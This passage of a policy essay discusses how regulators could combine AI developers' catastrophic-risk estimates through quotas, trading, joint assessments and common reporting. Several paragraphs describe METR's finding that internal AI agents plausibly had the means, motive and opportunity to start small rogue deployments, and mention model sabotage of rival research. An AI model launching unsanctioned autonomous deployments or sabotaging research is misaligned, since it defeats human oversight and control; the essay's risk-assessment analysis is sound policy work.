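A regulator that did not know how the risks overlapped could still set quotas of 1.5 each, because the total standalone risk would then be at most 3, and the combined risk could exceed that only if the models were more dangerous in combination. If A and B were interchangeable, the combined risk would be only 1.5, half of what the regulator was willing to accept. The developers would then have spent more on safeguards than the ceiling required, or kept useful models off the market unnecessarily.

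Quotas for unequal developers would have to be based on something, such as number of users or test scores, which raises the same difficulties as proportional shares. Letting developers trade quotas would avoid some of these difficulties, as it does for greenhouse gases, where a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. But trading can increase the risk from interchangeable models. If developers A and B are each allowed 3 and A sells 1 to B, A's limit falls to 2 and B's rises to 4. The quotas still sum to 6, but attackers can use B's model, so the total risk rises from 3 to 4. Trading is therefore safe only between developers whose risks are separate.

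If existing developers have used up all of a fixed ceiling, a new company cannot enter, even if its model is unusually safe and would draw customers away from more dangerous ones. The regulator could recalculate the quotas whenever a company enters, but each entry would then tighten the limits for everyone else. Under a total ceiling of 1%, five developers with equal, independent risks could each have a risk of about 0.20%, and a sixth would lower that limit to about 0.17%. Quotas based on past risk would be worse for careful companies, because the developers that had taken the most risk would get the largest quotas. Reserving part of the ceiling for newcomers would help, but existing developers would face stricter limits.

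Developers could not simply negotiate such quotas among themselves. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how much each will sell, and an agreement on which models each may release could look much like that. Limits set by a public authority under a law would be much safer legally. Sending each developer's estimates to the authority and not to its competitors would also help, because competitors could use them to plan their own releases.

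### One assessment of several developers

An outside body with access to several companies can learn things about each that the others could not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to a joint assessment. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month, assessing whether AI agents inside each company could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models.

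METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against attempts to stop them. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in 2026. The report's summary gives no probability for any company or for the four together. But because METR used the same question and period for all four, its method could be the basis for such an estimate.

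The assessment also included models that competitors might not have known about. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. For example, Axios reported in August that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. A rival cannot include a secret model in its baseline, so its but-for estimate could be wrong even if its calculations were correct.

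An outside body could also look for flaws that several developers share. In February, Anthropic expected other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, and listed sabotage of their research among the ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. A hidden defect in one company's model could therefore affect several companies at once. Developers may also train their models on the outputs of a competitor's model. According to Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's worries about doing this without permission is that the copy might have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. An assessor could ask every developer which outside models it used for training, research and monitoring, and identify any that several of them relied on.

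METR's access depended on the companies' goodwill, and any company could withdraw without the public finding out. In the three-developer example, if C withdrew from a similar assessment, the published total would be 9 instead of 12, and readers could not correct it. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR says it challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

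An assessor can make a joint estimate without comparing companies publicly. It could collect each company's figures in confidence and publish only the total for each hazard and an explanation of how it treated overlap. Outsiders could not check the separate figures, so they would have to trust the assessor more, but a second body with the same access could check them.

A legal duty to take part would prevent companies from quietly withdrawing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal, would require frontier developers to test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the power to act on them. These duties cover each developer's own models, but an agency that received every developer's results on the same risks would be well placed to combine them.

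Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common standard for reporting the risks of internal use under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice. The standard would make reports easier to compare, but it might still not be possible to add up the risks they describe. Williams and colleagues found that the EU code seems to permit some comparison with rivals' open models, so an agency combining reports under the code would need to remove the effect of any such comparison before calculating the total.

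### The information needed to combine reports

At a minimum, each developer's report would have to include the following:

- Estimates for the same scenarios over the same period. One company's 2% per decade and another's 0.2% per year may describe almost the same risk. The companies also need to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Reports* are about harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.
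- A standalone estimate for each scenario, with the developer's actual safeguards in place. A developer should not assume that it would be more careful without competitors, because the purpose is to measure the models as they are.
- The assumptions it made about other developers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that it is often unclear whether a baseline includes competitors' current systems, or whether an estimate should allow for systems they are expected to release. It warns that counting expected systems could lead every company to behave recklessly, partly because it expected the others to.
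- Evidence of how far its failures would coincide with those of others, such as which training methods and safeguards it shares with them and whether the same attackers could use its model instead of theirs.

The fourth item can change the total considerably. Suppose five developers each report a standalone risk of 4.19%. The total risk is 4.96% if 4 percentage points of each figure come from the same flaw, as in the earlier model, but 19.3% if all five risks are independent.

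In the three-developer example, each additional piece of information narrows the range:

| What the regulator knows | Possible total risk, in chances per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Standalone risks of 9, 9 and 3 | 9 to 21 |
| Also, that C's catastrophe is separate and cannot happen in the same year as the biological attack | 12 to 21 |
| Also, that the same attacks would succeed with A's model or B's | 12 |

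These ranges again assume that models are no more dangerous in combination. A regulator would have to test that assumption separately, because D and E would each correctly report a standalone risk of zero. Neither company could test its model with the other's unreleased one, so an outside body would have to do this too.

Critics could object that a total of 4.96% looks far more exact than the guesses behind it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no comparable history, and it may fail in ways that nobody has seen.

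However, most of the uncertainty comes from the developers' own estimates, not from combining them. If five developers have equal standalone risks, and their models are no more dangerous in combination, the total is between one and five times the individual figure, depending on how much the risks overlap. The August estimates for novel biological weapons differed by a factor of 400 before anyone had considered overlap.

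With a range that wide, a regulator might be unable to tell whether the industry was meeting a limit. If the limit for novel biological weapons were 1 in 1,000 per decade, a risk of 1 in 50 would be twenty times too high and a risk of 1 in 20,000 would be well within it. The regulator could apply the limit to the upper end of the range, which would give developers a reason to look for better evidence, but also a reason to report a narrower range than the evidence justified. Someone other than the developers would therefore have to decide how wide the range should be.
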